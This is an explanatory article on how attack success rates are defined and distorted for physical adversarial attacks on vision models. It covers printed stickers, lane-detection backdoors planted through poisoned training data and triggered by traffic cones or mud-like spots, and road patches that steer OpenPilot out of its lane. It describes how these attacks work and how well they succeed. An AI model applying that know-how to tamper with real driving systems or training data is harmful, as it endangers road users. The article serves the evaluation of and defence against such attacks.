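# Attack success rate for physical attacks on perception models, and its pitfalls

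## What an attack success rate counts

A physical adversarial attack uses an object printed, placed or projected in a scene to make a model misread camera images of it, without editing the image file. The object has to work after being printed and photographed, from distances and angles that the attacker only partly controls. Examples in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), include printed patches, eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, and textures on solid objects. In an early test, described in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed subtly altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled an image classifier. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*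 (2026), volunteers wore printed patches, and the tests by distance and angle used prints 24 cm square.

Researchers usually summarize such an attack with one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). It is the number of trials that count as successful attacks divided by the number of trials counted. A trial is the unit that receives one score, such as a photo, a video frame or a whole drive. The model under attack is called the target model, or in many papers the victim. Papers differ in how they define success and in which trials they count.

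### From one label to lanes, pixels and boxes

The simplest vision model is a classifier, which gives a whole image one label. The models that cars, drones and surveillance cameras rely on produce more than that. A lane model outputs each lane boundary as a row of points in the image or as the coefficients of a curve. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or building, to every pixel. A detection model draws boxes around objects. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each box as four numbers for its position and size plus a class label. Many detectors also give each box a confidence score, and the user picks a cut-off and ignores boxes that score below it.

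Attacks on these models grew out of attacks on classifiers. According to the literature review in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch against classifiers, and Xie and colleagues showed that altered images could also mislead segmentation and detection models. The scoring method also came from classification, so this section starts there.

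### The formula for classifiers

For a classifier, success means a wrong label. The standard formula adds one condition, that the label was right to begin with:

ASR = (trials right without the attack and wrong with it) ÷ (trials right without the attack)

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) defined a version of this for physical tests. They photographed a stop sign with and without stickers from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and paired the two photos from each position. The denominator was the number of pairs in which the classifier labelled the photo without stickers correctly. The numerator was the number of those pairs in which it gave the photo with stickers the label the attacker wanted, here "Speed Limit 45".

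That last requirement makes the attack *targeted*. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, so its success rate can be much higher. Eykholt and colleagues also put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it a "cash machine", and photographed it from 14 positions. The classifier labeled ten photos as cash machines and the other four as pitchers, so the targeted rate is 71.4% and the untargeted rate is 100%.

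The measure was in use before it was called attack success rate. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported it as an error rate on altered test images, which was 99.9% for a shallow classifier of handwritten digits and 89.4% for a deeper network. These rates include digits that the model misread even before they were altered, but this hardly matters on that data. A network of the same kind as the deeper one misread 0.94% of clean digits, and if all of those stayed wrong, excluding them would lower the 89.4% to 89.3%.

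*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) instead reported a "fooling ratio", the share of images for which the perturbation changes the predicted label. The true label isn't used, so an image counts as fooled even if its prediction changes from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one. The name was still in use in 2025, when *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues) reported a fooling rate of 69.1% for a simulated attack on a model that recognises targets in radar images.

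A recent statement of the formula comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who keep only the images classified correctly when clean. Their reason is that the model's ordinary errors would otherwise mix with the effect of the attack. From this definition a useful identity follows:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

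A classifier that is right 90% of the time is right 45% of the time under an attack with an ASR of 50%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also argue that the competing definitions of ASR, which count either changed predictions or wrong predictions, nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small. Neither condition is safe to assume for a perception model on a real street, where performance without an attack can fall well short of perfect and a patch may cover part of the object.

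Not every paper limits the rate to inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, divides by the number of all adversarial examples, as do Guo and colleagues. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) defines its targeted and untargeted rates over all attacked scenes. This makes no difference if the classifier labelled every image correctly before the attack, as it did in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018). When a paper reports an "ASR" without a formula, readers cannot tell which of these cases applies.

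### When an output is partly right

Unlike a label, a predicted box can be partly right, such as when it covers two thirds of a pedestrian. Researchers therefore measure how much it overlaps the true box and choose how much overlap counts as correct. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the two boxes divided by the total area they cover together. IoU runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

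Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 0.67. If the box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the shared area drops to 5,000 pixels, the covered area grows to 15,000, and the IoU is about 0.33.

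Suppose an attack caused the 20-pixel error. If a detection needs an IoU of 0.5, the model still found the car and the attack failed, but if it needs 0.75, the same box counts as a miss and the attack succeeded. Segmentation has the same problem, with pixels in place of boxes. If 1,000 pixels show road, and the model labels 800 of them as road along with 200 others, the IoU for road is again 800 ÷ 1,200. Lane detection often uses two thresholds, one for how close a predicted point must be to the true boundary and another for how many points must be that close.

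The threshold also determines which scenes count as correct without the attack, which makes the classifier formula awkward to carry over. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, an attack that lowers a scene's IoU from 0.52 to 0.49 counts as a success, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.51 counts as a failure despite doing far more damage.

Detection raises a further question because one image may hold many objects. Nguyen and colleagues write that "the success of an attack needs to be defined", and cite work that counts an image as fooled only if the attack suppresses every box in it. They also describe two measures that can disagree on crowded scenes: the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, and the average number of objects it finds per image. If an attack hides four of the five parked cars in a street photo, the detector still finds one, so the first measure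 doesn't change, even though the number of objects found drops from five to one.

An evaluation can report the drop in a model's average score instead of deciding whether each attack succeeded. For detectors and segmentation models, Guo and colleagues list such drops, for example in mean IoU over all classes, rather than a success rate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that averaging a detector's precision over several IoU thresholds removes the need to choose one. These are reasonable measures of damage, but a drop in a score is not a share of trials, even though some papers call the relative drop an ASR.

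### The choices behind a published rate

An ASR therefore depends on four choices, whether or not the paper states them: what a trial is, what counts as a success, which trials enter the denominator, and how to pool trials across frames, scenes and models. The thresholds above are part of the second choice, but the other three can change the ASR just as much.

The success rate depends on what counts as a trial. Eykholt and colleagues tested the same stickers on the same real stop sign in two ways. In the stationary test, the attack succeeded in all 15 photos, a rate of 100%. Then they filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it, tested every tenth frame, and got 84.8%. They expected a real vehicle to classify only some frames and take a majority vote before acting. If they had treated the whole drive as one trial and applied that vote, the same footage would most likely have counted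 as a complete success. The rate also depends on how each image is prepared. In the main tests, they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With a partly random crop, the average targeted rate for these stickers against the same classifier was 70%.

Neighbouring frames from one drive are also poor independent evidence, because they share the print, the sign and the light. A hundred of them are a much weaker guide to how a patch will perform on the next street than a hundred separate placements would be. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames do not allow a fair comparison of patches. It instead uses a laboratory with controlled lighting, life-sized cardboard figures as targets and a digital screen to display each patch. This makes the patches comparable under that setup, but it also removes printing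 from the test, so the researchers dropped the part of the optimisation that keeps colours printable.

### Ten trials and three rates

An example with invented figures shows why the denominator matters. Suppose a researcher photographs a parked car in ten places, first without an attack and then with one. Without the attack, the detector finds the car in seven places and misses it in three. With the attack, it misses the car in four of those seven places and still misses it in the other three.

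| What the rate counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All misses under attack, out of all trials | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| New misses, out of the trials right without the attack | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| New misses, out of all trials | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The middle row is the standard formula. Its denominator is the *attackable subset*, the trials that the target model gets right without the attack and that an attack can therefore spoil. The top row is the old error rate, which also counts mistakes the model makes without the attack. Because the detector already misses three cars out of ten, an object that has no effect scores 30% on the old error rate, but zero on the attackable subset.

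The bottom row is also valid, but it measures a different quantity, the share of all situations in which the attack turns a correct output into a wrong one. This is useful for knowing how much extra harm the attack would do across all ten places. The share is lower when the target model is weak, because there are fewer correct outputs for the attack to change.

Restricting the count to the attackable subset has two drawbacks. The subset is smaller, so each outcome affects the rate more. With seven trials, a single changed outcome moves it by 14 percentage points. The subset also differs from model to model. Suppose a second detector finds all ten cars without the attack and loses six of them with it. Its ASR is 60%, slightly worse than the first detector's 57%, even though it finds four cars under attack and the first finds only three. Models can therefore rank differently by ASR than by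 accuracy under attack, so a paper that compares models should report clean performance next to the ASR.

The filter also doesn't prove that the attack caused the error. Eykholt and colleagues write that their pairing of photos ensures this, but that seems too strong. Their experiments did not explicitly control ambient light, and two photos from the same spot can differ in other ways. Any sticker might also have confused the model. A control could test this by placing an ordinary object or print of the same size in the same place. In their road-sign tests, the classifier labelled every clean sign correctly, so the filter removed nothing and the success rate was the share of all attacked photos that counted as successes.

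Researchers can also drop trials from the denominator before scoring. Kurakin and colleagues printed codes in the corners of each page so that software could find and crop the pictures, and they discarded any photo in which the software failed to read a corner code. They reported this small loss, which was typically 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%.

Their main measure, the "destruction rate", had a much narrower denominator. It is the share of adversarial images that stop fooling the classifier after being printed and photographed, counting only images that the model got right when clean and wrong after the digital attack. Suppose a model gets 90 clean images right, the digital attack spoils 60 of these, and 15 of the 60 recover when printed. The destruction rate is 25%, so 75% of the successful digital attacks survive printing. But only 45 of the 90 images the model originally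 got right, or 50%, are known to fool it when printed.

### Pooling over views and models

Pooling frames from different distances can greatly change the reported ASR. If an attack succeeds in 81 of 90 frames taken close to a sign and in one of 10 taken from far away, the ASR is 82% when the frames are pooled and 50% when the two distances are averaged with equal weight. A car that slows down as it approaches the sign records more close frames, which raises the pooled rate even though the attack hasn't changed.

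Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, respond to this by mapping the set of viewing conditions under which an attack succeeds, which they call the operational envelope, instead of reporting a single rate as their main result. They build a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real scene from photographs, fix a patch to an object in the reconstruction, and render it from many camera positions. Across 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of other views.

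They also checked the method against real photographs in seven scenes. The overall success rates from the reconstructions showed 99.30% agreement with the real ones, compared with 93.54% for the common shortcut of pasting a warped patch onto a flat image. The overall figure does not show that, in close views from a steep angle, the shortcut could predict high success where the physical patch almost never worked.

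The same thing happens when researchers pool results over models. *Transfer* is the use of an attack made with one model against a different model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation on a network called VGG-19 and tried it on six networks, including VGG-19 itself. It fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of images and the other five on between 53.6% and 73.5%. The average is 64.0% over all six networks and 61.3% over the other five. The 77.8%, 64.0% and 61.3% figures are all correct summaries of the same row of results. An attacker who does not know which model a car runs should care about the 61.3% average, or perhaps the 53.6% minimum.

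## Misread lanes counted by relative drop in accuracy

A lane detector draws several boundaries in each image, and an attack may spoil only one of them. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which describes an attack that makes lane detectors misread the road when a particular pair of traffic cones is in view. Their ASR formula gave very low rates, even though the detectors had visibly misread the lanes in the test images.

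### A backdoor triggered by traffic cones

The stickers and patches in the previous section mislead models trained on clean data. Han and colleagues instead plant a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that an attacker creates by slipping altered examples into the training data. The model then works normally until a particular object, the *trigger*, appears. Here it is two cones close together near a lane boundary, one upright and one on its side. The attacker could be an outside company that labels images for a car maker.

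An attacker who can tamper with the training data has far more power than one who can only put something on the road, so the two kinds of attack shouldn't be ranked on one scale. A backdoor's success rate also depends on how many training images the attacker altered. But a backdoor has a natural control, which is to show the same cones to a model trained on clean data. In example images from an earlier draft of the paper, the cones did not affect the predictions of such models.

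Han and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In the *poison-annotation* version, the altered training images show the cones with a wrongly drawn boundary. In the *clean-annotation* version, the altered images look correctly labelled to a human inspector but turn into different images when the training software shrinks them.

The researchers attacked four detectors that represent lanes in different ways. SCNN is a segmentation model that classifies each pixel as on or off a boundary. LaneATT adapts a method from object detection and adjusts preset candidate lines. UltraFast selects the position in each image row most likely to contain a marking. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve. To score all four the same way, they compared points along each predicted boundary with points along the true one.

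The images came from TuSimple, a public set of highway scenes released for a lane detection contest in 2017. Han and colleagues altered at most 100 of its 3,626 training images (2.8%) in the poison-annotation attack. They tested on 50 clean images and 50 with the trigger, so each image counts for two percentage points of a success rate.

### From points to a success

The ASR formula in their appendix has four steps. The first gives each predicted boundary a point accuracy:

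accuracy of a boundary = predicted points within a distance ε₁ of the true points ÷ all predicted points

The TuSimple contest sets this distance at 20 pixels and adds a second cut-off, an accuracy of 0.85. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticizes both numbers as unjustified. Twenty pixels also cover much more road far from the camera than close to it. The denominator is another problem, because a detector that correctly draws only the near half of a boundary scores 1, and one that draws nothing makes the formula divide by zero.

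The second step lists the accuracies of all the boundaries in an image. The third calculates a relative drop for each one:

relative drop = (accuracy without the trigger − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without the trigger

A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 both count as 0.5, which can mislead when models differ in clean accuracy. The last step applies a second threshold, ε₂:

ASR = images whose relative drop is at least ε₂ ÷ all test images

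An image has a list of drops, one per boundary, but the threshold ε₂ is a single number. The formula leaves unclear whether one boundary or all of them must pass the threshold.

Suppose an image has four boundaries, each with an accuracy of 0.95, and the trigger reduces one of them to 0.10. That boundary's relative drop is 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or 0.89, and the other three drops are 0. The outcome depends on how one reads the formula:

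| Rule | Value compared with ε₂ | Result if ε₂ = 0.2 | Result if ε₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Any boundary | 0.89 | success | success |
| Every boundary | 0 | failure | failure |
| Average of the boundaries | 0.22 | success | failure |

Under the average rule, the result also depends on how many boundaries the road has. The same damage to one boundary gives an average drop of 0.45 on a road with two boundaries and 0.18 on a road with five. At a threshold of 0.2, the attack would succeed only on the road with two.

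### Why the rate came out low

The paper's introduction claims a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the training data altered. The appendix reports that every model's attack success rate is "very low" and disagrees with all the results the researchers inspected. The paper does not define what counts as a success for the 96% figure, so nobody can check it or compare it with another attack's rate.

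The earlier draft used the researchers' own accuracy formula and reported an ASR close to 100% for LaneATT and UltraFast at several thresholds. The 96% may be left over from that formula, but this is a guess.

Han and colleagues give two reasons for the low ASR. The first is that ε₂ has to be fixed in advance and there is no realistic way to choose it. This is a fair complaint about any single rate, but it doesn't explain why the rates were low across the thresholds they tried. The second, more convincing reason is that the attack affects only the lane the car is driving in, while the ASR takes all the boundaries into account. This rules out the "any boundary" reading, under which the intact boundaries couldn't lower the ASR, but it fits the other two readings. Of those, the average rule is more likely, because the draft's version of the conventional accuracy averages over boundaries.

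In the appendix, the backdoored SCNN model is 94.40% accurate on clean images and 70.47% accurate on images with the trigger, a relative drop of 25%. The draft's figures for all four detectors after training with 100 altered images give relative drops of 21% for LaneATT, 23% for SCNN, 24% for PolyLaneNet and 29% for UltraFast. These drops are about what one would expect if the attack ruined one boundary in four. If most images had drops of this size, a threshold of 0.2 would count nearly all of them as successes and a threshold of 0.3 would count few. The published averages don't show how much the drop varied between images.

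Point accuracy also understates an error that begins some way ahead of the car. The draft explains that under the clean-annotation attack, the detected lane is right as far as the cones and wrong only beyond them. When the attack made SCNN read left turns as right turns, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.1%, a relative drop of 6%. The attack would count as a failure under almost any threshold, although the detected road bends the wrong way. The problem also arises without attacks. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato, 2022) warns that improving detectors purely on the conventional scores may have made them worse for driving.

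*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* points out that a lane-centring system needs only the two boundaries of the car's own lane. Scoring only those two would have been one way to fix the problem. In the example above, this would raise the average drop from 0.22 to 0.45 if the ruined boundary belonged to that lane. Han and colleagues instead left the success rate out of their main results.

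### Rotation angle

Their replacement is the rotation angle, the angle between the true direction of travel and the direction that the predicted lane implies. If the arrows u and v stand for these two directions, the angle is

α = arccos( (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|) )

where u · v is the dot product of the arrows and |u| and |v| are their lengths. The angle is 0° when the directions coincide and 90° when they are perpendicular.

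Under the poison-annotation attack, the average angle ranged from 18.5° to 25.7°, compared with about 1° to 3° for clean models. This is much better evidence than the 96%, because the angle is defined, has a baseline, and differs widely between attacked and clean models. It also measures the lane that the car would follow, so intact boundaries elsewhere on the road don't reduce it.

An average angle isn't a success rate, because it doesn't show how many images were misread. An average of 20° could mean that every image was off by 20°, or that half were off by 40° and the rest were correct. If the detector finds no lane, there is no angle to measure, though missing the lane may be just as dangerous.

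Han and colleagues also don't say how large an angle has to be before it matters. If the angle holds on the road surface and nothing corrects the steering, a car that is 20° off course moves 3.4 metres sideways over 10 metres of travel, and one that is 3° off moves about half a metre. The 20° error is clearly dangerous, but the danger of the 3° error depends on how long it lasts. A single image can't show that, but researchers can take it into account if they measure lateral deviation, the distance a car drifts sideways.

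Han and colleagues tested two real vehicles, and in one run the backdoored model steered a vehicle across its lane and into a roadside bush. On their project page, they list demonstrations with both vehicles at campus sites but give no success rate for them.

### Matching the lanes the attacker wanted

An evaluation can measure how closely a prediction matches the false lanes instead of how far it departs from the true ones. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, did this for attacks on LaneNet, an untampered segmentation model. They chose a set of fake lanes for each scene, altered the image to make the model detect them, and calculated the IoU between the detected and intended lanes. They used IoU because it reflects both how much of the target the attacker achieved and how much of the original scene remained.

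The average IoU was 0.720 when the attacker could change every pixel slightly, and 0.205 when the attacker could change only a 100 × 100 pixel square, but by any amount. Neither figure is the share of trials that succeeded, because Xu and colleagues set no IoU threshold for success. An IoU of 0.720 is close to complete success, since it is higher than the model's own score on real lanes and Xu and colleagues describe success as almost certain. Small errors lower IoU sharply for thin shapes. If the model draws a 10-pixel-wide line 5 pixels to one side, the IoU is only 0.33.

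The 0.205 is misleading for a different reason. The square changes only nearby lanes, so it scores badly against a target that covers the whole scene, but Xu and colleagues note that it can still cause the car to leave its lane. The same dilution lowered Han and colleagues' ASR, although here the measure has no threshold.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, turned the idea into a success rate. They reject the rotation angle because a larger angle isn't necessarily closer to what the attacker wants. Their backdoor, BadLANE, responds to brown spots that look like mud, and they test four goals: to make the lanes disappear, straighten them, rotate them, or shift them sideways. For each goal they work out the false lanes that a perfect attack would produce. Then

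ASR = points of the false lanes that the model reproduces to within 20 pixels ÷ all points of the false lanes

The ASR is calculated over the points from all test images, so each lane point counts as one trial. The formula is TuSimple's accuracy formula with false lanes in place of true ones. This puts a rough ceiling on the ASR, because a detector that places 95% of points correctly under normal conditions is unlikely to place many more than 95% of the false ones.

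The formula also seems to have a high floor. In the tests of a 60-pixel shift on PolyLaneNet, a plain white-square trigger scored between 52.6% and 52.9% whether it was left alone, moved, or covered with added snow. Rates this steady suggest that the trigger did nothing, and that the formula gives about 53% to a model that isn't reacting to it. An ASR for a model without a backdoor would have settled the question, but the main results don't include one. If the floor is real, the usable scale for LaneATT runs from about 53% to 95%. The cone attack of Han and colleagues, which averages 70.5% on that model, would be less than halfway up this scale and so weaker than it looks.

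The lowest scores are even higher for the straightening goal. All the attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared, including the weak ones, scored between 86% and 95%, and BadLANE led by only 0.45 percentage points on average. They suggest that the model's predictions with and without the trigger may largely overlap. That is plausible, because a straightened boundary shares its first stretch with the true one, and every shared point counts toward the attack's score even if the model ignores the trigger. Counting only the points where the false lane lies well away from the true one would exclude these shared points.

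Taken literally, the formula can't score the disappearance goal, since the target has no points to match. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, score that goal by the share of lanes that disappear and keep the point formula for shifts and rotations. Whether an empty output counts as a success depends on the goal. Xu and colleagues built a checker that deletes fake lanes. Against the attack that changes every pixel slightly, the checker cut the average IoU from 0.720 to 0.031, or to 0.046 when the attacker also tried to fool the checker. That attack had already wiped out the real lanes, so the car may be left with none. Xu and colleagues count this as a good defence because the car no longer relies on false lanes, but it would be a successful attack under the rule of Liao and colleagues.

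Liao and colleagues then average the results for different goals into one ASR. For their own attack on LaneATT with CULane, a set of urban driving images, they report 81.65% for disappearance, 73.45% for rotation and 74.19% for shifts, with an average of 76.41%. That average combines a percentage of lanes with two percentages of points. On TuSimple the average covers only disappearance and shifts, so the averages for the two datasets cover different mixes of attacks.

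The two papers report very different rates even with the same goal, model and dataset. Both tested the attack of Han and colleagues on LaneATT with TuSimple images and the disappearance goal. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 39.73%, compared with 88.17% for Liao and colleagues. The main reason is probably that Zhang and colleagues averaged over tests in which they varied the trigger's position, shape and size, the viewpoint, the light and the weather. Each team also built its own version of the attack, and the triggers may have differed.

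### Physical tests of the later backdoors

For a physical test, Liao and colleagues photographed real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. They report an ASR of 57% over 100 images for the shift goal on LaneATT, but don't say whether this means 57 images or 57% of the lane points. If it means points, the result is weak, because the least effective triggers in their digital tests on CULane scored 47% for the same goal and model. Adding simulated rain, blur and occlusion to the images lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%. They call these drops slight, but if the ASR counts points, the drops could equally mean that the backdoor had stopped working. Photographs of the same places without the cones would help show whether it had.

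Zhang and colleagues did include such a baseline. They had a backdoored LaneATT model control a small robot car on an indoor model road, and counted a run as a successful attack if the car left its lane. For each of three combinations of camera angle and lighting, they made 20 runs on a clean road, 20 with printed mud stickers on the road and 20 with dirt on the lens. The car left its lane in 5% to 10% of the clean runs, 90% to 95% of the runs with stickers and 75% to 85% of the runs with a dirty lens.

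These differences are far too large to be chance, even with 20 runs each. They are stronger evidence than any of the point scores, although the car moved at only 1 km/h on a straight road. The clean runs had no stickers on the road or dirt on the lens, so they don't show how often an untampered model would stray under the same conditions as the attack. Some of the effect may therefore come from the obstruction itself and not from the backdoor.

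## Road patches counted by how far the car drifts

Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a success when their robot car left its lane. This avoids the problems of scoring lane points, but a test with full-sized cars needs an exact definition of leaving the lane and a safe way to measure it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) defined success in metres and seconds.

The researchers attacked automated lane centring, a driver-assistance feature that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Their attack is a road patch with a dirt-like pattern that makes the lane model detect a lane that bends to one side. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works with more than 80 car models, and designed the patches with full knowledge of its software.

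A success rate per frame would be a poor measure of attacks on such a system. OpenPilot's steering can change by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second, so one misread frame moves a car at 45 mph sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. A patch has to mislead the model in frame after frame, and each steering error changes the camera's next view.

### The required drift and the time limit

A trial succeeds if the car drifts far enough to touch the lane line before a driver could react. For a car in the middle of its lane,

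required drift = (lane width − car width) ÷ 2

Sato and colleagues calculated the required drift from standard US lane widths and the width of a Toyota RAV4 with its mirrors, getting 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. With a highway lane of 3.6 metres, these figures imply a car 2.13 metres wide and a local lane of 2.7 metres.

The time limit is 2.5 seconds. A California handbook for commercial drivers allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to act, while British guidance uses 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the shortest total to avoid overstating the attack. These times are for braking, but the researchers argue that taking over the steering from an automated system is similar, because the driver is passive in both cases.

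Drift is the car's distance from the path it would have taken without the patch, not from the centre of the lane. A trial with no attack therefore scores zero, which is a useful baseline. But if a car on the highway starts 30 centimetres right of centre and the patch moves it 73.5 centimetres to the left, it ends up 43.5 centimetres left of centre. The trial counts as a success even though the car is still 30 centimetres short of the lane line.

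### What the 97.5% covers

The main test used 40 ten-second clips, half on highways and half on local roads, from a public set of recorded drives in California. For each clip, Sato and colleagues made one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, which gives 80 trials.

The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and in this test they existed only in software. For each frame, the software converted the image to a view from above, pasted in the patch and converted the result back to the driver's view. OpenPilot calculated a steering command from the altered frame. A simple motion model then calculated the car's new position, and the software shifted and rotated the next frame to match.

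Sato and colleagues repeated the test at three levels of visibility. The faintest patches succeeded in 78 of 80 trials (97.5%), and patches at the other two levels succeeded in all 80. The average time to success was 0.903 seconds for the faintest patches and 0.887 and 0.886 seconds for the others. The abstract gives these results as "over 97.5%" and "less than 0.903 sec", but 97.5% and 0.903 seconds are the exact figures for the faintest patches.

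The averages leave out failed trials, but this makes little difference. If the two failures had each taken 2.5 seconds, the average would rise only to 0.94 seconds. The choice of time limit probably matters little too, because successful attacks took, on average, less than half the time allowed.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers optimised a separate patch for every trial and then tested it on the same clip with the same motion model. The 97.5% therefore measures how often the method works when the attacker knows the road, the speed and the software, not how often one patch would work on passing cars. Two further tests partly address this. The success rate stayed at 95% or more when the car's position differed from the planned one by a metre on average. Patches made for one version of OpenPilot's lane model worked on other versions 63% of the time on average.

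The success rate also depends on the size of the patch. Patches 36 metres long succeeded in every trial, and patches 12 metres long in 66.25%. (The paper lists 90.75% for 24 metres, which must be a misprint if there were 80 trials, since each trial would count for 1.25 percentage points.) The researchers also drew a plain white line in the same area and kept the best of the positions they tried. In the 36-metre area, the line succeeded in 53.75% of trials, more than half the optimised patch's rate, but in the 12-metre area it succeeded in only 2.5%. A plain grey patch of the same size would be a closer control than the line.

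The success rule also assumes that the driver doesn't take over before the car starts to drift, so the success rate includes some drifts that drivers would have prevented. In a survey of 100 people who looked at frames from the drives, fewer than 25% chose to take over before the most visible patches took effect.

### From recorded drives to a real car

Sato and colleagues ran three other tests, each with a different measure of success.

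| Test | The attack | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Patch pasted into video | Required drift within 2.5 seconds | 78 to 80 of 80 trials |
| Model road at 1:12 scale | Printed patch, stationary camera | Steering angle | 24.5° left, against 23.4° planned |
| Driving simulator | Patch on a virtual road | Collision with a barrier or truck | 360 of 360 runs |
| Real Toyota Camry | False lane data injected in software | Collision with cardboard boxes | 10 of 10 runs |

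Only the test on the model road used a printed patch. OpenPilot steered 0.9° to the right without the patch, but with it steered between 20° and 24° to the left in all 12 lighting conditions, which ranged from the equivalent of sunset to an overcast midday. This is strong evidence that the pattern still works when printed, but the camera didn't move, so there was no drift to measure.

The simulator runs used a 70-metre patch and an older version of OpenPilot. They covered 18 starting positions in two scenes, with ten repeats of each. The perfect score shows that the attack is repeatable in those two scenes, but it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on other roads.

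In the Camry test, Sato and colleagues fed false lane data from the simulator into the car's software instead of placing a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten runs without it. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never engaged. The test shows that false lane data can cause a crash despite these safety features, but not that a patch on a real road would produce such data. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested the whole sequence, from a full-size patch to a moving car.

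### Accuracy and F1 against driving

Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, applied the highway rule to the four detectors that Han and colleagues had attacked, and compared the results with the two standard TuSimple scores. The first is accuracy:

accuracy of a line = image rows where the predicted point is within 20 pixels of the true point ÷ all sampled rows

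This formula divides by all sampled rows, unlike that of Han and colleagues, so a detector can't raise its score by drawing only the easy part of a line. But it also counts rows of sky as right when the detector finds no lane there, so the accuracy can stay above zero even if every point on the road is wrong.

The second score, F1, counts whole lines. A predicted line matches a true one if its accuracy is at least 0.85. Precision is the share of predicted lines that match, and recall is the share of true lines that the detector finds. Then

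F1 = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall)

If a detector draws three lines on a road that has two, and one of them matches, the precision is 1/3, the recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

Sato and Chen calculated both scores on 30 TuSimple clips, with one attack to each side, and used only the two lines of the car's own lane. For the driving test, they connected each detector to OpenPilot's steering software and simulated 20 highway drives, again with one attack to each side.

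They tested three attacks: the original road patch, a version for attackers who can query the detector but can't see inside it, and a single drawn line, which the attacker also finds by querying. The results for the drawn line were as follows, where a drift counts as a success only if the car goes to the side the attacker chose:

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | F1, attacked | Drift successes | Drift failures, no attack |
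|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 63% | 90% | 20% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 37% | 58% | 30% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 35% | 83% | 25% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 43% | 30% | 5% |

LaneATT has the best accuracy and F1 under attack, but its car drifts out of the lane most often. With the query-based patch, the higher a detector's F1 score, the more often the attack makes the car drift out. LaneATT has an F1 score of 77% and a drift success rate of 53%, compared with 72% and 50% for UltraFast, 69% and 43% for SCNN, and 42% and 25% for PolyLaneNet.

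Sato and Chen call the driving results "totally the opposite" of the conventional ones, which is too strong, because UltraFast does badly on both kinds of score under the drawn line. Part of the disagreement also comes from comparing accuracy under attack instead of the change in accuracy. PolyLaneNet has low accuracy even without an attack, but the drawn line lowers it by only 6% in relative terms, compared with 17% for LaneATT, 19% for SCNN and 33% for UltraFast. By relative drop, PolyLaneNet is the most robust detector under both the drawn line and the original patch, as it is in the driving test. Using the relative drop doesn't remove all of the disagreement, since it still ranks LaneATT second under the drawn line and ranks PolyLaneNet last under the query-based patch.

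The two kinds of score also come from different images. TuSimple images tend to be brighter and have more contrast than the recorded drives, and all four detectors were trained on TuSimple. Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT may be overfitted to that dataset. PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines, which helps on mostly straight highways.

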